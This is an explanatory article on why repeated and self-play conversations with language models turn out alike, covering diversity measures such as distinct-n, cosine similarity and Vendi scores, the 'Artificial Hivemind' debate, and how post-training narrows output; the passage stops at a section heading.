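# Why repeated conversations with language models turn out alike, and how prompting can vary them

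## What it means for conversations with a model to be alike

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It chooses each piece partly at random, so the same opening message can lead to a different conversation each time. Yet people who start the same long conversation many times tend to get similar openings, subjects and conclusions. When two copies of a model talk to each other, even their goodbyes can be similar. Researchers study what causes this similarity, how to measure it, and which instructions to a model can make its conversations more varied.

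Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a large test of this kind for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. A system card is the technical report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's researchers connected each of several Claude models to a second copy of itself, opened with an instruction such as "You may act freely in this open-ended context", and let the pair talk for 30 turns. A turn is one message by one speaker. A run is one complete conversation from a given starting point, and it is called a self-play conversation when copies of the same model take all the parts. Anthropic collected 200 self-play conversations per model.

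Suppose someone reads ten randomly chosen Mythos Preview transcripts side by side. The most common opening message expresses curiosity about the situation, asks what the other copy's experience is like, and requests an unrehearsed answer. By Anthropic's counts, about five of the ten would be mainly about uncertainty, chiefly the model's uncertainty about its own experience. A few might begin with a small joint project and drop it within a few turns. After that, the speakers either propose to stop or drift into repetition, and five or six of the ten would finish in coherent but circular talk about their failure to end the conversation. In one published transcript, the two copies discuss whether their uncertainty is genuine or performed, write a sonnet about it, declare the exchange over, and then keep trading emoji and farewells.

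About half of the ten conversations would have some other main subject, and their wording would differ throughout. Anthropic also varied the wording of the instruction, so the likeness persisted through at least small changes in the opening.

### How a model produces a turn

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* says a token for Claude averages roughly 3.5 English characters. The model writes each turn based on its context, which is all the text it is given. The context usually begins with a system prompt, in which the chatbot's operator sets the model's role, tone and limits for the whole conversation. The University of Virginia's vocabulary list for users of its own AI service calls this a hidden prompt, because the person chatting does not normally see it. All the turns so far follow the system prompt, up to a maximum length called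 the context window.

The model uses this context to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the process until the turn is complete.

Nothing else carries over from one turn to the next. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the service by default keeps no record between requests, so the programmer sends the full conversation each time. The programmer can also write the model's earlier replies by hand. For self-play, a short script builds each speaker's context by copying in the other's messages as if a human user had typed them.

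Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model draws a token. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 moves them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and 2 moves them to about 0.67 and 0.33. The most likely token remains the most likely at any setting. Raising the temperature enough to reach a very unlikely idea also lets in many unlikely tokens that make no sense. Some recent models don't let users adjust the temperature. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, lists it in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* among the settings that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores. Users who want more variety from such a model have to get it through the text they send.

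The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, they turn the model into an assistant using example conversations, people's rankings of alternative answers, and reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated outputs more likely.

### Three kinds of sameness

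A single conversation can keep returning to the same content, separate runs of one model from the same starting point can resemble one another, and different models can give similar responses to the same prompt. Researchers usually discuss the opposite of each, namely within-conversation, across-run and across-model diversity. The distinction matters because a finding about one often tells us little about the others.

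A conversation with a model can be highly repetitive without resembling other conversations with the same model. A February 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, describes two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that began a reasonable discussion of rock climbing and ended by repeatedly sending each other the same two slogans about climbing grades. An attractor state is a style, subject or loop in which a model's long conversations repeatedly settle. In one set of runs with OLMo, an open model, the conversations ended differently. One shrank to sparse verse about breathing, another passed an AI risk-assessment framework back and forth word for word, and a third was still developing a discussion of Martian identity when the turns ran out. The experiment used five differently worded openings, which might account for some of that variety, but several other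 models settled into roughly the same pattern under all five. There were so few runs per model that the results are more an illustration than a measurement.

Another of Anthropic's tests shows the opposite combination, with varied conversations following a common course. The researchers repeatedly sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi". One run produced a Shakespearean play with two cows and a grudge-holding crow, and another an emoji tower that gained a floor with every greeting. No two plots matched, but the runs followed a fairly consistent arc: about seven turns of confusion, the choice of some form of entertainment, 50 to 100 turns of escalation, often with a climax at a round number, and finally replies of single emoji or a bare "hi". Whether these runs count as alike therefore depends on whether one compares their plots or their arcs.

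One model's conversations can also resemble each other yet differ from another model's. Consciousness was the dominant subject in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's self-play conversations and in fewer than 5% of Mythos Preview's, although both models come from the same company and received the same kind of invitation. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found a similar pattern with models from several developers. They had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, and converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then subtracted each topic's average embedding so that the topic would not dominate the comparison. The embeddings of different models' messages began in a shared region and moved apart as the debates went on. When the researchers repeated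 selected debates three times, each model's runs ended in comparable regions.

Ko and Geiping's numerical evidence for separate regions is weaker than it looks. They report a separation score above one for every model, but the formula gives a score above one for practically any data, and a score of two for a pair of models whose endpoints are distributed identically. Four of the eight models they list score below two. The plotted paths and the repeated debates are better evidence for separate regions.

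The best-known example of sameness across models is a one-line request for a metaphor about time. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 50 times each. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river. The next most common comparison, to a sculptor, appeared in 18.4%, and some responses offered several comparisons. Each response was a single answer, so the task can't show whether a model repeats itself within a conversation. It does show sameness across runs, because the overall share could not reach 80% unless individual models repeatedly chose the river.

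In principle, a model's responses can vary from run to run even when another model produces the same range of responses. If two models each chose evenly among the same ten metaphors, repeated runs of either would vary a good deal, but someone who switched from one to the other for fresh ideas would find no new metaphors.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes repetition within one model from homogeneity across models, and reports a great deal of both. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models, asked for a motto for a self-help page, produced the identical line "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared several phrases in their descriptions of a phone case. Schaeffer and colleagues, responding to the paper, object that answers to the same prompt tend to have similar embeddings even when their ideas differ, and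 that nobody had collected human answers for comparison. Their objection bears on how much sameness there is, but it doesn't explain away the identical motto or the river example.

### How small leanings add up

A model does not need to favour one option overwhelmingly at each turn for whole conversations to come out alike. Suppose that a conversation has five turns, and that each turn offers two options, such as staying on a subject or changing it, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Two runs make the same choice at a given turn if both take the likelier option (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both take the less likely one (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which gives 0.68 in total. The probability that they make identical choices at all five turns is

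(0.64 + 0.04)^5 ≈ 0.15.

With even odds at every turn, the chance that two runs match completely is 0.5^5, or about 0.03. The leaning makes a complete match nearly five times as likely. Ten runs form 45 pairs, so we should expect six or seven identical pairs with the leaning and one or two without it. A reader would probably also regard two runs that differ at one turn as much the same conversation. Two runs agree on at least four of the five turns about 49% of the time with the leaning and about 19% with even odds.

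Over 30 turns, a complete match becomes very rare in both cases, though it is still about ten thousand times more likely with the leaning than with even odds. At that length, a reader would notice partial agreement instead, since the two runs would match on about 20 of the 30 turns with the leaning, compared with 15 for even odds.

This example assumes that the turns are independent, but in real conversations each turn becomes part of the context for the next. Dependence can make runs more alike than the example suggests. If the first choice fully determined the other four, two runs would match throughout with probability 0.68 instead of 0.15. Dependence can also make runs less alike, when an unusual first choice leads one run to subjects that the other never reaches. The example shows only that modest preferences are enough to make runs quite similar, even when earlier turns have no influence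 on later ones.

### Who is affected

Writers and people looking for ideas are the most obvious group affected by similar answers. Jiang and colleagues sorted 26,070 open-ended requests that people had made to GPT-4 and found that 58.0% involved creative content and 15.2% involved brainstorming (a request could fall under both). A person who asks once may be happy with the answer. Similarity becomes a problem when many people ask, or when one person asks repeatedly hoping for something new. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a review of research on variation in model outputs, cites evidence that different people who use language models as creative aids arrive at more similar ideas. It also notes that sameness is the aim for other tasks, such as factual questions.

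A second group builds simulated people, for social research or for games. In *Exploring and Controlling Diversity in LLM-Agent Conversation*, Chu, Chen and Nakayama (2024) ran ten simulations from each saved starting state. They point out that varied dialogue helps researchers explore how individuals or groups might react. If all ten simulations take the same course, they provide little more information than one, and their agreement may reflect the model's tendencies more than the people it simulates. Developers who generate synthetic dialogues to train or test other systems face much the same problem, since a thousand near-copies provide little more information than a few dialogues would.

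Researchers who try to infer a model's character from its conversations use similarity across runs as evidence. One strange transcript could be an accident, but a habit that recurs in half of 200 runs needs an explanation. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per self-play conversation and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.2, a difference far too large to be chance. Anthropic describes such patterns as distinct "personalities", but says it is unclear when they are more than trained habits of style. It is also unclear how much they depend on the opening instruction. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a magazine interview about Claude's self-play conversations, Anthropic's Kyle Fish says he had expected the states seen in them to take considerably more steering to produce, and was surprised that generic prompts were enough. Even so, 200 rewordings of an invitation to act freely sample only a narrow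 range of the ways a conversation can begin.

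## How differences between conversations are measured

Researchers first developed most measures of diversity for sets of short answers, and later adapted some to conversations. Two invented sets of answers to a request for a metaphor about time show why the choice of measure matters. The first set contains "Time is a river" twice and "Time is a thief" twice. The second contains one image in four wordings: "Time is a river", "Hours flow like water", "Years drift slowly downstream" and "Minutes stream past us". Someone collecting ideas would prefer the first set because it has two images, while someone tired of the same phrases would prefer the second.

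### Five measures for a set of texts

The simplest measure counts words. Distinct-n compares the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts with the total number:

distinct-n = number of different n-word sequences ÷ total number of n-word sequences

The first set has 16 words, only five of them different, so its distinct-1 score is 5/16, or about 0.31. All 16 words in the second set are different, so its score is 1. Distinct-n measures only lexical diversity, so swapping in synonyms could raise the score without adding any ideas. The score also depends on length. Words such as "the" and "is" repeat often, so a long text usually scores lower than a short one by the same writer, and a comparison is fair only if the texts are of similar length.

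Mean pairwise cosine similarity uses embeddings instead of words. The cosine of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction, and it is usually close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. For n texts with embeddings x₁ to xₙ, the measure is the average over all pairs:

mean cosine = sum of cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

The average similarity between pairs of sentences can't show on its own whether a set consists of a few separate groups or of mild variations on one theme. Suppose one set has two identical sentences about a river and two identical sentences about a thief, and a second set has four different wordings of the river image. Suppose also that identical sentences have a cosine of 1, a river sentence and a thief sentence have 0.7, and any two wordings of the river image have 0.8. The first set has two pairs at 1 and four at 0.7, which average (2 × 1 + 4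 × 0.7)/6 = 0.8. Every pair in the second set is at 0.8, so its average is also 0.8.

The Vendi score turns the same cosines into an effective number of different texts. The calculation starts with a square table that holds the cosine of every text with every other text, and 1 for each text with itself. Dividing every entry by n gives a table whose eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, add up to one. They describe how the content of the set splits into independent patterns: one large eigenvalue means that the texts mostly share a single pattern. The score is

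Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

It equals 1 if all the texts are identical and n if every pair has a cosine of 0. The first set, with two ideas, has eigenvalues of 0.85, 0.15, 0 and 0, and scores 1.53. The second, with four rewordings of one idea, has one eigenvalue of 0.85 and three of 0.05, and scores higher, at 1.80. High cosines between answers to the same request also narrow the range of scores. Four answers with different ideas, all at a cosine of 0.7, would score only about 2.2.

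Effective rank measures how many directions the texts spread in. It begins by subtracting the average embedding from each text's embedding, and then finds how much of the remaining variation lies along each independent direction. If pᵢ is the share along direction i, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

In the first set, all the variation lies on the line between the river and the thief, so the effective rank is 1. The four texts in the second set are equally far apart, like the corners of a tetrahedron, so they vary equally in three directions and have an effective rank of 3. The effective rank would still be 3 if their cosines were 0.99 instead of 0.8, because it doesn't depend on the size of the differences. Schaeffer and colleagues encountered this problem when they asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics. Time was the least varied topic by mean cosine within each model but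 the second most varied by effective rank, because the small differences among the river answers ran in many directions.

The effective number of ideas avoids embeddings. A person or a language model labels each text with its main idea, and the same formula is applied to the shares of the ideas:

effective number of ideas = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is now the share of texts that express idea i. The first set has two equally common ideas and scores 2, while the second has one idea and scores 1. Unequal shares reduce the number. Three ideas with shares of 80%, 10% and 10% have an effective number of about 1.9, nearly the same as two ideas with equal shares, so it helps to report the share of the commonest idea as well. The labels are the weak point. If the labeller treats a tide and a river as one idea, the number falls, and no rule settles how fine the labels should be.

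| Measure | Two images, each given twice | One image in four wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Mean pairwise cosine (higher means more alike) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Vendi score | 1.53 | 1.80 |
| Effective rank | 1 | 3 |
| Effective number of ideas | 2 | 1 |

The set with two ideas scores higher only on the labels. Someone who wants more ideas could therefore see three of the other measures improve when only the wording has changed.

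### Following a conversation over time

A long conversation has an order, and a single score for the whole transcript hides it. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, simulated conversations among copies of a model, usually three, over hundreds of rounds. They cut each run into stretches of ten rounds and computed one embedding per stretch, eₜ for stretch t. From these they calculated three distances:

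distance from the opening = 1 − cos(eₜ, e₁)

distance between adjacent stretches = 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁)

distance between runs at the same stage = 1 − the average of cos(eᵢₜ, eⱼₜ) over all pairs of runs i and j

The first two describe within-conversation diversity, and the third describes across-run diversity.

A conversation might start with gardening and move, one stretch at a time, to soil, then geology, then the surface of Mars. If each step turns the embedding by 30 degrees in the same plane, the distance between adjacent stretches is always 1 − cos 30°, or about 0.13, while the distance from the opening grows from 0.13 to 0.50 and then to 1. The conversation drifts far by both measures, but each stretch could still be narrow, with the speakers spending ten rounds making one point and agreeing with it.

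Conversely, if every stretch covered gardening, tax law, chess and Mars in equal parts, the embeddings of the stretches would hardly differ and both distances would stay near zero, even though each stretch was broad. Kong and colleagues therefore also compute a Vendi score for the messages within each stretch and divide it by the number of messages. This score would be low in every stretch of the first conversation and high in every stretch of the second.

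A flat curve for distance from the opening might mean that the conversation has settled on one subject. It might also mean that the speakers keep changing the subject, since chess and tax law can be equally far from an opening about gardening. The distance between adjacent stretches distinguishes the two cases, because it stays high only if the subject keeps changing.

When runs are compared at the same stage, a run that covers gardening and then Mars differs at every stage from one that covers Mars and then gardening, although both contain the same subjects. The average distance between runs is also unreliable when there are few runs, since three runs form only three pairs. Kong and colleagues estimated its standard error at 0.066 with three runs per model and 0.033 with six. Most of their comparisons used three, so a small difference between two conditions could easily be noise.

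The measure of vocabulary is the number of different words used since the start of a run. Unlike distinct-n, this count can never fall, and a rising curve is hard to interpret without a baseline. Even a program that drew words at random, with the same frequencies as the transcript, would keep adding rare words it had not used before. By round 500, such a program would have produced 3,382 different words on average, compared with 3,572 in the real conversations.

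Gibberish can score well on several of these measures. Kong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a small model, Qwen-7B, for diverse output, and the distance between its runs increased significantly. When they read the transcripts, they found that each run had degenerated into repeated, often meaningless strings. The distance had increased because these strings differed from run to run.

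Raising the temperature produced another kind of gibberish, with a different pattern of scores. When the temperature rose from 0 to 2, the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 grew about 36-fold, but the distance between its runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02. Random strings contain many different "words", and the embedding model probably gave all of them nearly the same embedding because none had a recognisable meaning. Nonsense can therefore score very high on vocabulary and very low on embedding distance, or high on embedding distance as well if each run repeats its own nonsense. None of the five measures tests whether a text makes sense, so researchers have to read samples or count only the texts that pass a separate quality check.

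### What counts as too similar

The formulas don't define how much similarity is too much. The best-known attempt to answer that question for language models is "Artificial Hivemind" by Jiang and colleagues. They used GPT-4o to select 26,070 open-ended requests from 37,426 short English ones, creating a dataset called Infinity-Chat. For the main test, they gave more than 70 models 100 of these requests, which people had checked, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They reported 25 of the models in detail.

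For each model and request, the researchers computed the average cosine similarity between pairs of the 50 answers. This average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the models. For comparison, answers paired at random from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

They also tested whether min-p sampling would help. This method discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's, which reduces the nonsense produced at high temperatures. They report that 81% of pairs still had a cosine similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8, when the fraction was 0.1 and the temperature was 2.

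Schaeffer and colleagues object that random pairs are far too easy a comparison. One such pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen, which share no subject, vocabulary or format. They found a median cosine similarity of about 0.11 for pairs like this, and only about one in 2,000 reached 0.8. Two people answering the same question would also give answers far more alike than that, so greater similarity than random pairs doesn't show that the respondents think alike.

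A fairer comparison uses answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for such pairs in the answers of 43 models from the original study. They first used a clustering program to group the answers to 50 requests by their embeddings, and took pairs from different groups. For 15 of the requests, they also had a language model label the core idea of each answer in a sample. Pairs found with the first method had a median cosine of 0.72, and 32% of them were above 0.8. With the second method, the median was 0.70 and 20% were above 0.8. A cosine above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea.

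Part of the original finding holds up in this comparison. Of the same-request pairs, 61.2% score above 0.8, which is 1.9 times the share for different-idea pairs under the first method and 3.1 times under the second. At a threshold of 0.7, the ratio falls to between 1.3 and 1.5, because more than half of the different-idea pairs pass as well. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because Jiang and colleagues' figure describes answers from one model at a time, whereas the different-idea pairs come from the pooled answers of many models. I expect answers from one model to be closer together even when their ideas differ, which would account for part of the excess.

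No single cosine threshold could work for all requests. With the clustering method, the typical cosine between different ideas ranged from 0.26 for one request to 0.90 for another. Answers to a narrow request, such as one for a short product description, have less room to differ than answers to a request for a story. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested how well cosine identifies shared ideas in general. When they compared a pair of answers with the same idea to a pair with different ideas, the same-idea pair had the higher cosine about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

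Jiang and colleagues also examined how similar answers group together. They had 25 models each write 50 metaphors for time, then plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. The plot showed a large group of answers about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. One version of their paper says that the answers "form just two primary clusters", while another more cautiously describes two prominent regions in the plot.

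A two-dimensional map is a poor basis for counting groups of texts, because an embedding has hundreds of dimensions and the map keeps only the two directions in which the texts vary most. In Schaeffer and colleagues' repetition of the test, those two directions accounted for between 25% and 41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model. Three clustering methods applied to more of the dimensions found from 4 to 41 groups per topic at the main settings. That range is too wide to establish how many groups there are, and some coarser settings found exactly two in the original study's answers.

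The labels show more clearly that one image dominates and many others are far less common. Of Schaeffer and colleagues' own answers, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% used a weaver, which was only the fourth most common image. In the original study's answers from 43 models, the river appeared in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%.

Much of that tail comes from models that answered the request with a list of several metaphors, which adds many images at once. Counting all the images in Schaeffer and colleagues' answers gives an effective number of 6.2. Without the lists, which came from five of the 15 models, the effective number falls to 1.9 and the river's share rises to 85%. Two equal clusters would give an effective number of 2, so the time metaphor looks slightly more uniform after this correction than in the original description.

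Using time as the example also makes answers look more alike than they are on average. Answers from the same model had a mean cosine similarity of 0.85 for time, the highest of the twelve topics, and 0.74 for food, the lowest. The average over all topics was 0.805, close to the original study's result. The two groups of researchers therefore found about the same similarity but disagree about what it means.

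For each request, Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers from 25 models, selected the 50 most alike, and counted how many models had produced them. The average was about eight. The expected number would be one if each model had its own distinctive answers, and about 22 if the models were interchangeable, since each model would then have a 12.5% chance of being left out of 50 answers drawn at random (25 × 0.875 ≈ 21.9). Eight is well short of complete mixing, but there is no figure for 25 human writers to compare it with.

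That gap affects the whole dispute, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity and a large share of human writers might choose that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers by paying online workers to respond to three requests, but dropped the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Infinity-Chat includes 31,250 human ratings, but these concern how good the answers are and which ones people prefer.

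Kong and colleagues compared six open discussions on Reddit with long model conversations matched for topic and length. The human discussions moved 0.14 further from their openings on the cosine scale and had higher Vendi scores, which suggests that models show less within-conversation diversity than people do. The comparison doesn't measure across-run diversity. Measuring that would require several separate groups of people to discuss the same question from the same starting point.

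Jiang and colleagues take the min-p test as a reason to change how developers train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about other methods, especially since min-p's inventors collected human ratings that show no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test, rewording requests raised several embedding measures, which supports the narrower point that changes other than training can affect the scores.

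### Similar meaning in different forms

Both sides rely heavily on a single embedding for each answer. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such embeddings match people's judgements in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers from Infinity-Chat, with three ratings per pair. On the first day they rated overall similarity from 1 to 5. On the second day they rated meaning and form (layout, sentence structure and tone) separately.

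The cosine similarity of whole-answer embeddings had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs in the same order and 0 would mean no relationship. Its correlation with the ratings of form was 0.14, too small to distinguish from chance. Qiu and colleagues got a higher correlation with meaning, 0.61, by matching each sentence in one answer with the closest sentence in the other and averaging the cosines in both directions. These figures are uncertain because there were only 90 pairs, and the researchers had edited some of the answers to vary their form more. Still, people's overall ratings depended on form as well as meaning, and whole-answer embeddings largely failed to capture form.

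Two answers can have a high cosine similarity even when they contradict each other. In one pair, two models explained what a "linear graph" is, meaning a chain of points joined by lines. One wrote a long, formal answer with headings, properties and applications, and the other wrote a short, informal one. In the first answer, the points at the ends have one connection, but in the second, every point has two. The cosine similarity was 0.85, above Jiang and colleagues' threshold, but the raters gave the pair 2 out of 5 for overall similarity, 3 for meaning and 1 for form.

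Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 requests, using 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. To put the measures on a common scale, they calculated

N = (D_random − D_between) ÷ (D_random − D_within)

Here D_within is the average distance between two answers to the same request from the same model, D_between is that average when the answers come from different models, and D_random is the average for pairs of answers drawn at random from all models and requests. N is 1 if answers from different models are as close to each other as answers from the same model, and 0 if they are no closer than random pairs.

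The models gave similar content but differed in wording and conversational habits. For embeddings, the three distances were 0.101, 0.176 and 0.895, so N = (0.895 − 0.176)/(0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.91. N was only 0.34 for overlap in wording, measured by the share of short word sequences that two answers have in common. It was lower still for conversational habits, such as opening with a stock phrase like "Great question" (0.12) or closing with an offer of further help (0.10).

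The 0.91 needs some caution, because D_random comes mostly from answers to different requests, the same easy comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. Replacing 0.895 with 0.30, the approximate distance between different ideas in Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis, would lower N to about 0.6. This is only an illustration, since the two studies used different embedding models. Qiu and colleagues use N to rank the measures and report the raw distances next to it. Those distances show that a model's answers are clearly closer to each other than to other models' answers, even in meaning.

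The choice of measure can reverse a trend. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. The embedding distance between different models fell by 10%, which suggests that they are converging, but the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%, which suggests that they are diverging. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of them. The distance between answers from the same model changed more consistently, falling on 17 of the 22 measures with a significant change. The evidence that individual models have become more repetitive is therefore stronger than the evidence that different models are becoming the same. The models also differed in size and design from year to year, so the study can't identify the cause of these changes.

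## How training narrows a model's answers before a conversation starts

Conversations run from the same starting point tend to begin alike, even though the first reply has no earlier turns to repeat. Much of this similarity comes from post-training. Researchers measure its effect by comparing a finished model with its base model, the version at the end of pretraining. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper mainly about a prompting method, reports this comparison for Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Semantic diversity, calculated as one minus the mean pairwise cosine similarity, was 22.5% for the base model and 5.3% after preference training.

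*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that a base model begins an answer with many plausible next tokens, while post-training sharply concentrates the early probabilities on fewer tokens. These early tokens matter most for diversity because they often determine what the rest of the answer is about.

Text from base models can also be less varied than real text. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compared base models' continuations of short passages with the real ones. In one comparison, a diversity score related to the Vendi score was 457 for the real text and 419 for the model's, about 8% lower. This drop is much smaller than the one in Tulu 3, although the two studies used different measures.

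### Preference training, step by step

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue to train the model to predict text, but on example conversations. Preference training comes next. In its classic form, the model writes several answers to a request and people choose the better of two. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score r, so that differences in score predict people's choices:

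probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. If A scores 0.5 higher, it wins about 62% of the time.

Finally, the developers adjust the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

The KL divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. The number β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model near its starting point. The best solution gives each answer y the probability

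p_new(y) ∝ p_start(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means that the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to one. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains on the comparisons directly, but it aims for a solution of the same form.

This procedure can turn a mild preference into near-certainty. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and people prefer the first 62% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.5. The trained model should then produce the first answer 2.7 times as often as the second if β is 0.5, and about 148 times as often if β is 0.1.

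*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. Without the penalty, a model can maximise its average reward by giving the highest-scoring answer every time. Diversity may be lost even with the penalty. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) cite theoretical work in which common reward settings still lead to a solution concentrated on few answers.

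### A preference for familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* looks for the cause in the comparisons themselves. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. The paper proposes that raters therefore favour typical text slightly, even when it is no better, and calls this typicality bias. It uses the starting model's log-probability for an answer as a measure of how typical the answer is:

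r(y) = q(y) + α log p_start(y)

Here q(y) is the true quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the solution above gives

p_new(y) ∝ p_start(y) × exp(q(y)/β) × exp((α/β) log p_start(y))

The last factor equals p_start(y) raised to the power α/β, so it combines with the first:

p_new(y) ∝ p_start(y)^γ × exp(q(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive bias makes γ greater than 1, which favours answers that were already likely. Suppose a model has three equally good jokes about coffee and tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If γ is 2, squaring the shares gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and rescaling these to total 100% gives 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. The chance that two runs produce the same joke rises from 38% to 50%. If γ were 5, the model would tell the first joke about 92% of the time.

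A temperature of 0.5 squares the probability of each possible next token, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Here the squaring applies to whole answers instead, so a user can't simply reverse it by setting the temperature to 2.

The account fits requests with many equally good answers, where a slight preference for the familiar can decide between them. It might also help explain why models from different companies give similar answers. If their base models learned from similar text, the same answers would be typical for all of them, and sharpening would push every model towards those.

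*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when one base model was used to measure typicality and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival.

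In a second test, on four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. This is weaker evidence, because the test didn't hold quality constant and better answers may be more probable. In one of the datasets, the ratings also came from GPT-4, not people.

Differences in quality may also explain part of the HelpSteer result. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and the clearer one may be both more helpful and more predictable.

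The size of the effect is harder still to establish. The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the estimates of α come from the average log-probability per token. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the formula gives an exponent of 6.7, which would be a drastic effect. If raters respond to the per-token average instead, the exponent for a 200-token answer is only 1 + 0.57/(0.1 × 200), or about 1.03, which is comparable to lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.97. The data therefore support a bias in the proposed direction, but not the paper's claim that it plays a central role.

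*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes how much the model favours predictable writing when it judges texts. This result also fits the account poorly, because if training had taught the model a general preference for the familiar, that preference would probably show up in its judgements too.

### Narrow examples

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) attributes narrowing that happens before preference training to the example conversations the model learns to imitate. If those examples cover few subjects and styles, the model's answers will too. Raters' tastes can't explain this narrowing, because they don't influence the model until preference training.

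Researchers asked base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 for stories beginning "Once upon a time", and used another model to label features such as the main character's name, the place and the genre. Larger base models told more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger post-trained models generally told less varied ones. In separate training experiments, diversity fell as the model fitted the examples more closely, and adding more examples reduced it further. A larger model can fit the same examples more closely, which would explain why size increases variety before post-training and reduces it afterwards.

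Springer and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the training. During pretraining, their models learned to write a short description of a text's content before the text itself. During post-training, the models learned from the example answers but not from the descriptions attached to them, so that the range of content would stay as broad as it was after pretraining. For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between an ordinary fine-tuned model and the base model. Most of the narrowing in this case was therefore in what the model wrote about.

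Fine-tuning can also make a model more varied if the examples are varied enough. Skobelev and colleagues trained four small post-trained models on people's answers to three large social surveys. They divided how often two of a model's answers matched by how often two people's answers matched. For three of the models, this ratio began between 1.6 and 2.9, so they repeated themselves more than people did. With enough survey data, the ratio came close to 1 for all four models on all three surveys. On programming problems, the ratios began between 0.74 and 1.64, so some models started out more varied than human programmers. Fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1, whether they began above or below it.

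### Which stage removes the most variety

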